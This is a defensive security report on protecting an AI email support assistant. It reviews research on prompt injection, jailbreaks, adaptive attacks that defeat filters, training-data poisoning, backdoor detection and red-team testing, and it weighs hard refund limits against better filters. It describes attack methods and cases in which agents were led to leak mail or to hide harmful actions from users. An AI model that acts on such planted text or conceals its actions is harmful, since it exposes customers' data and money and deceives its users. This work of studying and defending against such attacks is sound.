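A model that looks up emails can leak them, because it can repeat anything in its input. Telling it to keep other customers' details confidential is a weak control. In the OpenAI campaign, encryption kept the reasoning from outsiders, but the model could read it, and attackers got the model to write it out. A stronger control is for the search program to establish who the customer is and fetch only that customer's records. The model cannot disclose an email it never received, however the request is worded. This works only if the identity check is sound, so a name typed at the bottom of a message should not be enough to open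 an account's history.

### What the support assistant needs

Encrypted weights, two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data are reasonable defences against theft for a developer with a secret model. A generic control mapping might also recommend them to a company whose model is public, and the company could then spend most of its security budget protecting a file that anyone can download. RAND excludes public models from its framework because, once a model is public, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it". Imitation of a public model matters little for the same reason.

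The customers' emails need most of the attention. Besides the mailbox, there may be copies in backups, in the search program's index and in logs of what the model received, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. The tool by Hodgson and colleagues is meant to direct users to their own system's "most relevant risks", which here means locating the emails before the weights.

That order changes if the company has trained the model on the correspondence. A thief who copies the weights can then question the model for as long as it takes, with no rate limit or logs, so the company should protect the weight files at least as carefully as the mailbox.

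## Limiting what untrusted text can make a model do

Restricting access to a mailbox does not protect customers' correspondence if an email can get the support assistant to send it out. The assistant already has permission to read the mailbox and send mail, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider can trick it into using privileges that the outsider lacks. Programmers can normally fix this by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. But David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so operators can only reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it does.

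### Why labels on the text are not enough

Developers can mark where the system prompt ends and a user's message begins in a model's input. These markers help, but they are one of several cues the model uses.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about prompt injection, describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models tell apart different parts of their context, such as a user's message and their own reasoning. A model could mistake text in a user's message for its own reasoning if the text was written in the same style. When the researchers reworded such text so that it no longer resembled the model's reasoning but meant the same to a human reader, average attack success fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

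The missing boundary also leaves vendors without a complete fix. In July 2026, Willison reported Håkon Måløy's finding that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helped write, spreading them from file to file. After 144 days to work on a fix, Microsoft still had none that covered every form of the attack. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating such weaknesses as structural risks and managing them through system design, operating limits and monitoring.

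### Jailbreaks call for different controls

Jailbreaks exploit much the same weakness, but the harm usually lies in the answer itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. Taking away the model's tools does not prevent this, and marking untrusted text does not help much because the user's whole message is the attack. The developer has to rely on the model, or a separate filter, to recognise a harmful request or answer.

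Prompt injection mostly does harm through the agent's actions, such as sending a file, paying money or deleting something. An operator can block these actions even after the injected text has misled the model. Restricting the agent's tools therefore works well against prompt injection but poorly against jailbreaks, although many tables of defences put both attacks in the same row.

Jailbreaks are the smaller worry for the support assistant, because anyone who wants forbidden text from its model can download the model and work on a private copy. A customer might still get the assistant to write something embarrassing in the company's name.

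### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most published defences against either problem try to recognise attacks. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type | Defences | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks |
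|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark off trusted from untrusted text, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add a warning tuned against known attacks | Above 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to look for signs of an attack | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the rest |
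| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Each attack was a loop. The attacker proposed a text, scored how well it did against the defended system, kept the most promising versions and revised them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use calculations on a model's internals to work out which tokens to change.
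- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that come closer to success.
- Search has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, here with at most 800 queries for each scenario.
- Human attackers write and revise the texts themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers attacked each defence with whichever of the four methods seemed most likely to beat it, and used gradients only against RPO. In the 29 scenarios that people and the search program both attacked, the program succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The most successful person who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

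The gap between fixed and search attacks was widest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, the simulated office environment that CAISI also used, had success rates as low as 1 per cent, while the search attack raised them above 95 per cent. The 1 per cent figure came from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. With two other models, the fixed attacks beat Spotlighting 28 per cent of the time. The search attack was less successful on GPT-5 Mini, where it beat Spotlighting in 47 per cent of scenarios and Prompt Sandwiching in 69 per cent.

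The results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, show what each defence against prompt injection cost and what it gained.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
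| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The prompting defences had almost no effect on either resistance or task completion. Filters have trouble because many of the successful attack texts read like routine office procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also stop much legitimate mail, and these false alarms become a serious problem at high volume.

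Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets and feedback that included the filters' confidence scores. They wanted to know whether a defence can fail, not how much effort that takes or how often it would happen in normal use. They caution against ranking the 12 defences by these figures, because the tests differed. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a wider defence.

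### Layered defences and newer models

Combining controls helps, though less than tests with one fixed prompt suggest. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested a combined defence on two small models that anyone can download. The defence marks the user's message as data, adds a reminder of the safety rules, and has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context before releasing it. The table gives the share of 300 forbidden requests on which the attacker succeeded, with one fixed prompt and with up to ten attempts.

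| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder of safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the reminder and Spotlighting look equally good in the fixed test, but Spotlighting is about twice as easy to beat when the attacker can try again. A company that relied on the fixed results could easily choose the weaker defence.

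Most of the layered defence's advantage came from checking the answer. On Qwen, adding a second input measure lowered the fixed-test rate from 20.3 to 18.3 per cent, and adding the check on the answer lowered it further to 9.7 per cent. The two input measures tend to fail together because both depend on the model obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The check reads only the answer, so it is not exposed to the attacker's message.

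The defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a set of harmless questions worded to resemble harmful ones, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent for Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent for Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried to spare honest users by applying the defence only to messages that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks.

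Larger commercial models resist jailbreaks much better, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves. VentureBeat cites an outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at first and 78.5 per cent in longer conversations.

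The best public comparison of how well different companies' models resist prompt injection comes from the red-teaming contest that CAISI reported on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that worked through tools such as email (4.8 per cent) than against coding agents (2.5 per cent).

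Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the entrants did not run out of ideas. But they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks of this kind. A real attacker would first have to find out what the company's assistant can do, and might do so by asking it a few questions.

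Newer models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. In a later Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, says the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the new model as the company's most robust yet on an outside benchmark for injection.

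Part of the gain comes from safeguards added around the model. In web browsing, Anthropic found that an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent with its improved safeguards, but only to 7.6 per cent with an older set. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent, according to VentureBeat. One Opus 5 result, no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, also depends on an extra safeguard. A company that runs its own model on its own server gets none of these safeguards and has to build or buy equivalents.

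Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes more. In an early 2026 comparison, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic reported how the success rate of attacks grows with repeated attempts, while OpenAI and Google did not.

The strongest claim so far concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action before the agent carries it out, and other checks scan incoming text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an outside evaluation that ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Code, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding tool.

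That is a good result, but the test had two weaknesses. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so for the newer Claude models this was closer to a fixed test than an adaptive one. Also, ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests. If all 720 runs were independent, the true success rate for similar attacks would probably be below 0.4 per cent. If each scenario counts only once, that bound rises to about 4 per cent. Willison reports that later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger found a way past auto mode, which Rehberger says works 80 per cent of the time, though it exploited the agent's surroundings and was not prompt injection in the usual sense.

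### Limits that hold when the model fails

The other kind of control restricts what a model can do after an attack has fooled it, since some attacks will succeed. Willison identifies three abilities that together let an agent leak data to a stranger: reading private data, reading text from strangers, and sending information out. The support assistant has all three, and removing any one of them would prevent such a leak.

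Sending data out is usually the easiest action to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests through which an attacker could receive stolen data. It does not stop prompt injection, so planted text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security said that the mode removes some functionality and is not meant for everyone.

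More generally, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, a rule David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the assistant handles a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do. The operator can enforce this in ordinary software, where clever wording does not loosen the restrictions.

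Some designs go further and separate instructions from data outside the model. In a plan-first design, a model decides which tools to use, and in what order, from the user's request alone. The system opens emails or web pages only after that, so text planted in them cannot add a step to the plan. Planted text may still corrupt the details a step uses. For example, if the plan is to send a report to whatever address an email gives, whoever wrote the email chooses the recipient.

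Nasr and colleagues did not test such designs, including one called CaMeL, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that the designs suit a limited set of tasks and "noticeably reduce the utility" of an agent. Five of the paper's 14 authors also helped design CaMeL, so they were not neutral. Still, anyone can check the main argument for these designs without running tests, since a plan written before the attacker's text arrives cannot depend on that text. Dziemian and colleagues, whose contest found attacks that worked across many models, also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions about what to do.

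The support assistant does not fit a pure plan-first design, because the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. The company could instead write a plan itself for each common kind of email, and let the model choose a plan and fill in an order number. An attacker could then make the model pick the wrong plan, but could not add a new one. Emails that fit no plan would go to staff, so the assistant would handle fewer emails.

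Hard limits can also have gaps. In January 2026, Willison described how a single planted email could make Superhuman AI, an email assistant, send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. The product restricted where data could go, but its list of permitted sites included one that lets anyone collect information from visitors. Superhuman fixed the problem. This was an ordinary mistake in a rule, which a vendor can correct completely, as it can with the memory flaw in vLLM.

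An attacker does not need injection if the model's permissions are loose enough. In June, Willison noted reports that people had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link them to a new email address. The chatbot could do this without checking who owned the account. A better filter would have had little to detect, because linking a new address is a normal request when it comes from the owner.

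### Human approval

How well human approval works depends on how often the system asks for it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testers saw a clearly dangerous command on screen in place of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also got worse with practice, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

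Anthropic was making the case for a product that asks people for approval less often, and the testers were working in a test environment where they had little to lose. People guarding their own company's money might well do better. But a fall from 17 to 5 per cent within the same study is hard to explain by the setting alone, and it suggests that a system should ask for approval only for the few actions that matter. Users also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

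Staff who approve refunds also shouldn't rely on the assistant's own summary, because an attacker may have shaped it. In the contest, successful attackers got agents to hide the harmful action in their final answers. The approval screen should instead show the order, the payment and any earlier refunds, fetched by a program that never reads the email.

### Whether a costly attack deters

Defenders of filters can reasonably reply to *The Attacker Moves Second* that few attackers have a research laboratory's patience, and that even a skilled attacker may prefer an easier target. Bayoumi and colleagues aim only to make attacks harder with their own defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a first success from 13 to 46.

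The best evidence for this view comes from a case much like the support assistant. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with a short list of things it must never do in response to an email. Willison, who reports the case, found the result surprising but would still not connect such a system to anything that could do irreversible damage. The attackers had one target and could not see inside the system, and their failure is weak evidence about what someone with more skill or more to gain could do.

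However, 46 queries is not many, and Bayoumi and colleagues needed only about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card to attack each request. Attacks also take much less effort once somebody has written a template that works, because later attackers can copy it without any of its author's skill. In the contest, one template worked with minor changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a single entrant had contributed every version of it.

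An attack is worthwhile if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the value of the time and money it takes. A filter lowers the chance of success and increases the time or money needed, while a limit on refunds lowers the gain. An attacker might spend an evening getting past a filter for a large refund but not for a small one, so the filter deters attacks better when refunds are limited.

### A better filter or a refund limit

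Suppose the support assistant can issue refunds of up to $100, and attackers send it 1,000 emails in a 30-day month, each asking for the maximum. The company can buy a better filter, or it can have the payment program reject any refund above $20 that staff have not approved. It can also limit the total of unapproved refunds to $100 a day.

| Controls | Monthly loss to known attacks | Monthly loss to attackers who adapt |
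|---|---|---|
| Present filter | $2,000 (2% succeed) | $60,000 (60% succeed) |
| Better filter | $500 (0.5% succeed) | $40,000 (40% succeed) |
| Present filter, $20 limit per refund | $400 | $12,000 |
| Present filter, $20 limit per refund, $100 daily limit | $400 | At most $3,000 |

The better filter and the $20 limit do about equally well against known attacks, and a vendor's fixed test would make the filter look excellent. Their results differ when attackers adapt. The $3,000 is the only figure in the table that doesn't depend on an estimate of how often attacks succeed. It follows from the daily limit, provided the payment program enforces the limit and the model cannot change it. An instruction in the system prompt not to refund more than $20 would not provide the same guarantee.

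With these limits, honest customers who are owed more than $20 have to wait for a member of staff, and an attacker could use up the daily allowance on purpose so that everyone waits. The company should look at its past refunds before choosing the limits. If nearly all of them were below $20, a $20 limit will inconvenience few people and leave staff with only a handful of decisions a day.

An approval step on its own would be a weak control if staff behaved like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. They would approve 86.4 per cent of the fraudulent requests, letting through about $52,000 of the $60,000. Staff would probably notice 600 unusual refund requests in a month but might not notice six. Approval works better after the limits have been applied, because few requests then reach a person and each comes with the payment record.

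A refund limit does not protect the correspondence, because it does not restrict the mail tool. Protecting the correspondence requires the separate restrictions on the mail tool and the search program. Even with those in place, the assistant could give a customer false information, and the company has to rely on the model and the filter to prevent that. A better filter is therefore worth buying if the price is reasonable and it does not block much legitimate mail, but the company should set the limits first.

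## Guarding against poisoned data and hidden backdoors

A refund limit in the payment program applies no matter why the model misbehaves. The cause may be a customer's email or a backdoor that the model acquired in training, and the backdoor's trigger may look harmless to any filter.

### How poison gets in, and why ordinary tests miss it

Anyone who can publish a web page may contribute to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of one typical training dataset. Developers then train the model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, often supply these examples.

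The company with the support assistant does neither kind of training. It downloads a finished model, which includes the effects of any data poisoning at either stage and anything the uploader added to that copy.

A backdoored model passes ordinary question-and-answer tests because the questions almost certainly do not contain the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and they usually behaved normally even when the input contained a phrase similar to the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners do not help either, because a backdoor is part of the weights.

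### False documents in the search store

A false page among the company's help pages leaves the weights unchanged and affects the assistant only when the search program fetches it, so deleting the page ends the problem.

Text that the assistant retrieves needs different controls from training data. The company can restrict who may edit the help pages, keep earlier versions, and record which passages the assistant received with each question, so that staff can trace a wrong answer to its source. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend controls on retrieved text in addition to tracking where training data came from. If the company adds old emails to the retrieval store as examples, restricting who edits the help pages is no longer enough, because any customer can add text to the store by sending an email.

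### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study by Souly and colleagues that tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Researchers had assumed so, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models received more clean text, generally about 20 tokens per parameter. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

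The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters but only 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion. As training sets grow, an attacker has more places to plant documents but needs about the same number of them.

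The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, although it is only a nuisance and doesn't steal anything. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and with one added in fine-tuning that made a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

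The experiments did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, or whether a few hundred poisoned documents could make an agent take harmful actions in particular circumstances. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models.

The count of 250 is not a general threshold. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied a subtler poison whose success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. With this poison, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data to poisoned data can create a backdoor in small models. A developer therefore cannot show that a dataset is safe just by showing that very little of it is suspect.

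### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows where each dataset came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. This protects against an attacker who swaps or alters data after collection, or who supplies data under a false name. A public web page that was poisoned before collection can still get through, because its record will be accurate.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend careful data sourcing and checks on where models come from. Their report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They also say that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and outside models it uses. The case for provenance records rests on reasoning rather than a measured miss rate. The clearest benefit of these records comes after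 someone finds poisoned data, when a developer with good records can work out which models were trained on it.

### Screening the data

Draganov and colleagues tested the same kinds of filter on two types of poisoned data. The first was a standard backdoor whose examples contained an odd word. The second was meant to make a model fond of a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and its examples looked harmless. The table shows the share of examples that each filter flagged.

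| Data | Word-frequency filter | Language model as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor | 100% | 100% |
| Subtler poison | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Subtler poison, filter adapted to the attack | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |
| Clean data (false alarms) | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Without special knowledge of the attack, the reviewing model flagged a larger share of the clean data than of the subtler poison. Even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what the target was, it missed at least 94.2% of the poisoned examples. None of the 11 defences they tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. One defence, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, prevented the effect for only one of four targets.

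These tests assume a strong attacker. In most of them, every fine-tuning example was poisoned, and the researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice. But Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that harmful training data can pass screening.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit to their poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This gives the defender an advantage against crude poison, but it may not recognise subtler poison no matter how long it inspects the data.

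### Testing the trained model

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Three is a small sample, though. An audit that misses 63 per cent of such models would still catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers had also not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and backdoors are designed to be hidden.

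When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly, a judging model noticed something off in every evaluation of a model with the planted preference, compared with 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones, whether or not the preference needed a trigger.

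### Scanning for backdoors

TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations that get a model from outside usually cannot see its training data. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is quick and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but it is less effective on large ones. Searching for the trigger takes much more computing power and was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions. For large language models, they consider traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

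Microsoft's scanner, published soon afterwards, greatly narrows the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out phrases that recur, and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's internal activity and its output. It needs only the model's files. It often does not need to find the exact trigger, because an approximate one may set off the backdoor.

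According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed response, a miss rate of 12 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, where the output varies.

The scanner assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and that the model memorised them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They instead take a model they assume is clean, train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, and look for prompts on which the two still differ. This detected several kinds of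 hidden behaviour, and an attacker who knew of the method could not evade it without weakening the backdoor. However, their test prompts included a few groups chosen because they were close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to contain such prompts, but a company with a less suitable collection might detect less.

Other scanners have done worse outside the conditions they were built for. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but the detection rules failed against an attacker who adapted to them. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did.

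### Retraining or replacing a suspect model

Retraining is an unreliable way to remove backdoors because they can survive safety training. *From Poisoned to Aware* attributes this to the difficulty of finding the triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which training the model against attacks made its backdoors harder to detect.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a newer training method that improved backdoor removal when the defender did not know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

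According to AI News, the main option after Microsoft's scanner flags a model is to discard it. The replacement should have a different base model and different fine-tuning data, since a model that shares either may have the same backdoor.

### What "data governance" leaves out

Suppose three developers each mark "data governance" as their control against poisoning. One keeps a list of its datasets, another filters out odd words, and the third has a language model review every example. All three marks are truthful, but an auditor who sees only the marks cannot tell these controls apart. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the two filters missed none of the standard backdoor poison but about 95 and 99 per cent of the subtler poison. Nobody has measured what the list would miss.

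The same mark would mean almost nothing for the company with the support assistant, because it did not choose the training data and cannot inspect it. The company could write a more useful entry in that row: "Microsoft's scanner, run on this copy of the weights; covers fixed-response backdoors added by fine-tuning; missed 5 of 41 in tests."

The company can then estimate how useful a scan would be. Suppose that one in 1,000 models like the company's has a backdoor of that kind, a figure invented for illustration. A clean result would lower the chance to about one in 8,000. A flag would be harder to interpret because the scanner's false-alarm rate is uncertain. Even if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models, it would still match the published result of passing 13 out of 13 about half the time. At that rate, a flagged model would have less than a 2 per cent chance of containing a backdoor.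 It could also have a flaw that nobody planted, since Reese and colleagues found that models sometimes learn exploitable shortcuts by accident. The company should probably discard a flagged model anyway, because trying another public model takes little effort.

But a backdoor that made the assistant send correspondence to a stranger would probably produce varied outputs, and the scanner has been tested on such backdoors in only six models. The company should therefore rely mainly on the limits it has already placed on the mail tool and refunds.

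The company should also avoid fine-tuning the model on customers' emails, because strangers would then be writing part of its training data and could poison it. This is another reason to look up old emails instead.

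## Testing for vulnerabilities before and after release

The company has to test whether the limits on the mail tool and the refund system protect customers, both before release and after later changes. Testing reduces risk only if someone then fixes the problems found. If a tester finds that the assistant will reveal one customer's order history to another, customers are still exposed until someone restricts the search program.

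*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a flaw that let outsiders extract a model's training data. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

### From scope to retest

Before attacking an organisation's systems, professional testers agree with the organisation on rules of engagement. These specify which systems are in scope, what kind of attacker to imitate, which actions are forbidden and how the testers will report what they find. Sinha and colleagues say that the organisation should state what it wants to learn and protect good-faith testers from legal action, and that the testers should respect the agreed limits and disclose flaws responsibly.

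For the support assistant, the attacker could be a stranger without a password who wants refunds or other customers' correspondence. This person can send any number of emails and practise on a private copy of the model. The test would cover the inbox, the search program, the mail tool and the refund system, but not the email provider's servers. Testers should use a copy of the system with invented customers, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

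Defining the attacker first helps the company avoid tests that don't matter much. Critics cited by Sinha and colleagues complain that jailbreak researchers often ignore whether a web search would turn up the same forbidden content. An attacker who wants refunds has little use for such content, so the company should spend most of its testing time on the tools.

After fixing a flaw, the company should repeat the original attack, try new variations of it, and check that ordinary requests still work. Repeating only the original attack would show only that the company had blocked one particular email.

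Some flaws in AI systems have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues compare them to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers generally consider unpatchable. Manufacturers patch particular exploits where they can and add other safeguards that make attacks harder. The paper recommends recording an unpatchable weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate entry. A company could then mark one malicious email as dealt with while still listing prompt injection as open.

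A new model, a new tool or a rewritten system prompt can undo an earlier fix, so each is a reason to test again. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes two alternatives to occasional tests: continuous automated attacks, and "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. Purple teaming would suit a small company because the person who can change a vulnerable tool, such as a mail tool, sees the attack as it happens.

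### Five kinds of test

| Method | What it can find | What a clean result means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanning: a program searches source code and installed packages for known kinds of flaw | Ordinary software flaws, known malicious packages | The scanner recognised nothing in the files it read | It cannot judge how a model will behave, and it may miss code copied from another project |
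| Penetration testing: people try to break into the running system | Software flaws, exposed servers, ways to steal weights or data, excessive permissions | These testers did not get in during the time they had | The testers may leave the model out |
| Automated attack suites: a program sends the model many attacks | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, some data leaks | The system resisted these attacks | Fixed attacks go out of date, and automatic scoring misses harm that nobody thought to define |
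| Human red teaming: people play a particular attacker | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, and ways to combine them with excessive permissions | These people failed with the skill, time and access they had | The team may test only the model, or imitate an unrealistic attacker |
| Independent evaluation: outsiders test the system or review the developer's own tests | Any group, depending on access | The evaluators found no serious problem in what they could see | The developer may restrict what they see or publish |

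These tests cover poisoning and backdoors worst, because a test is unlikely to include the trigger. An independent evaluator with access to training records has a better chance of finding them, but the company with the support assistant has no such records to share and would still need a specialised backdoor scanner.

Testing can also miss either the AI model or the software around it. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers about conventional cybersecurity red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers reported a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. These findings cover only published research, and companies may test more broadly than they publish. Still, a buyer should ask whether a tester normally covers the model, the surrounding software, or both.

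For example, AI specialists might find that the assistant nearly always refuses a dishonest refund, while software specialists find that the refund program accepts requests only from the assistant. Even then, one successful malicious email could cost the company a large sum if the refund program accepts any amount the assistant sends. A team testing the whole system would try sending such an email.

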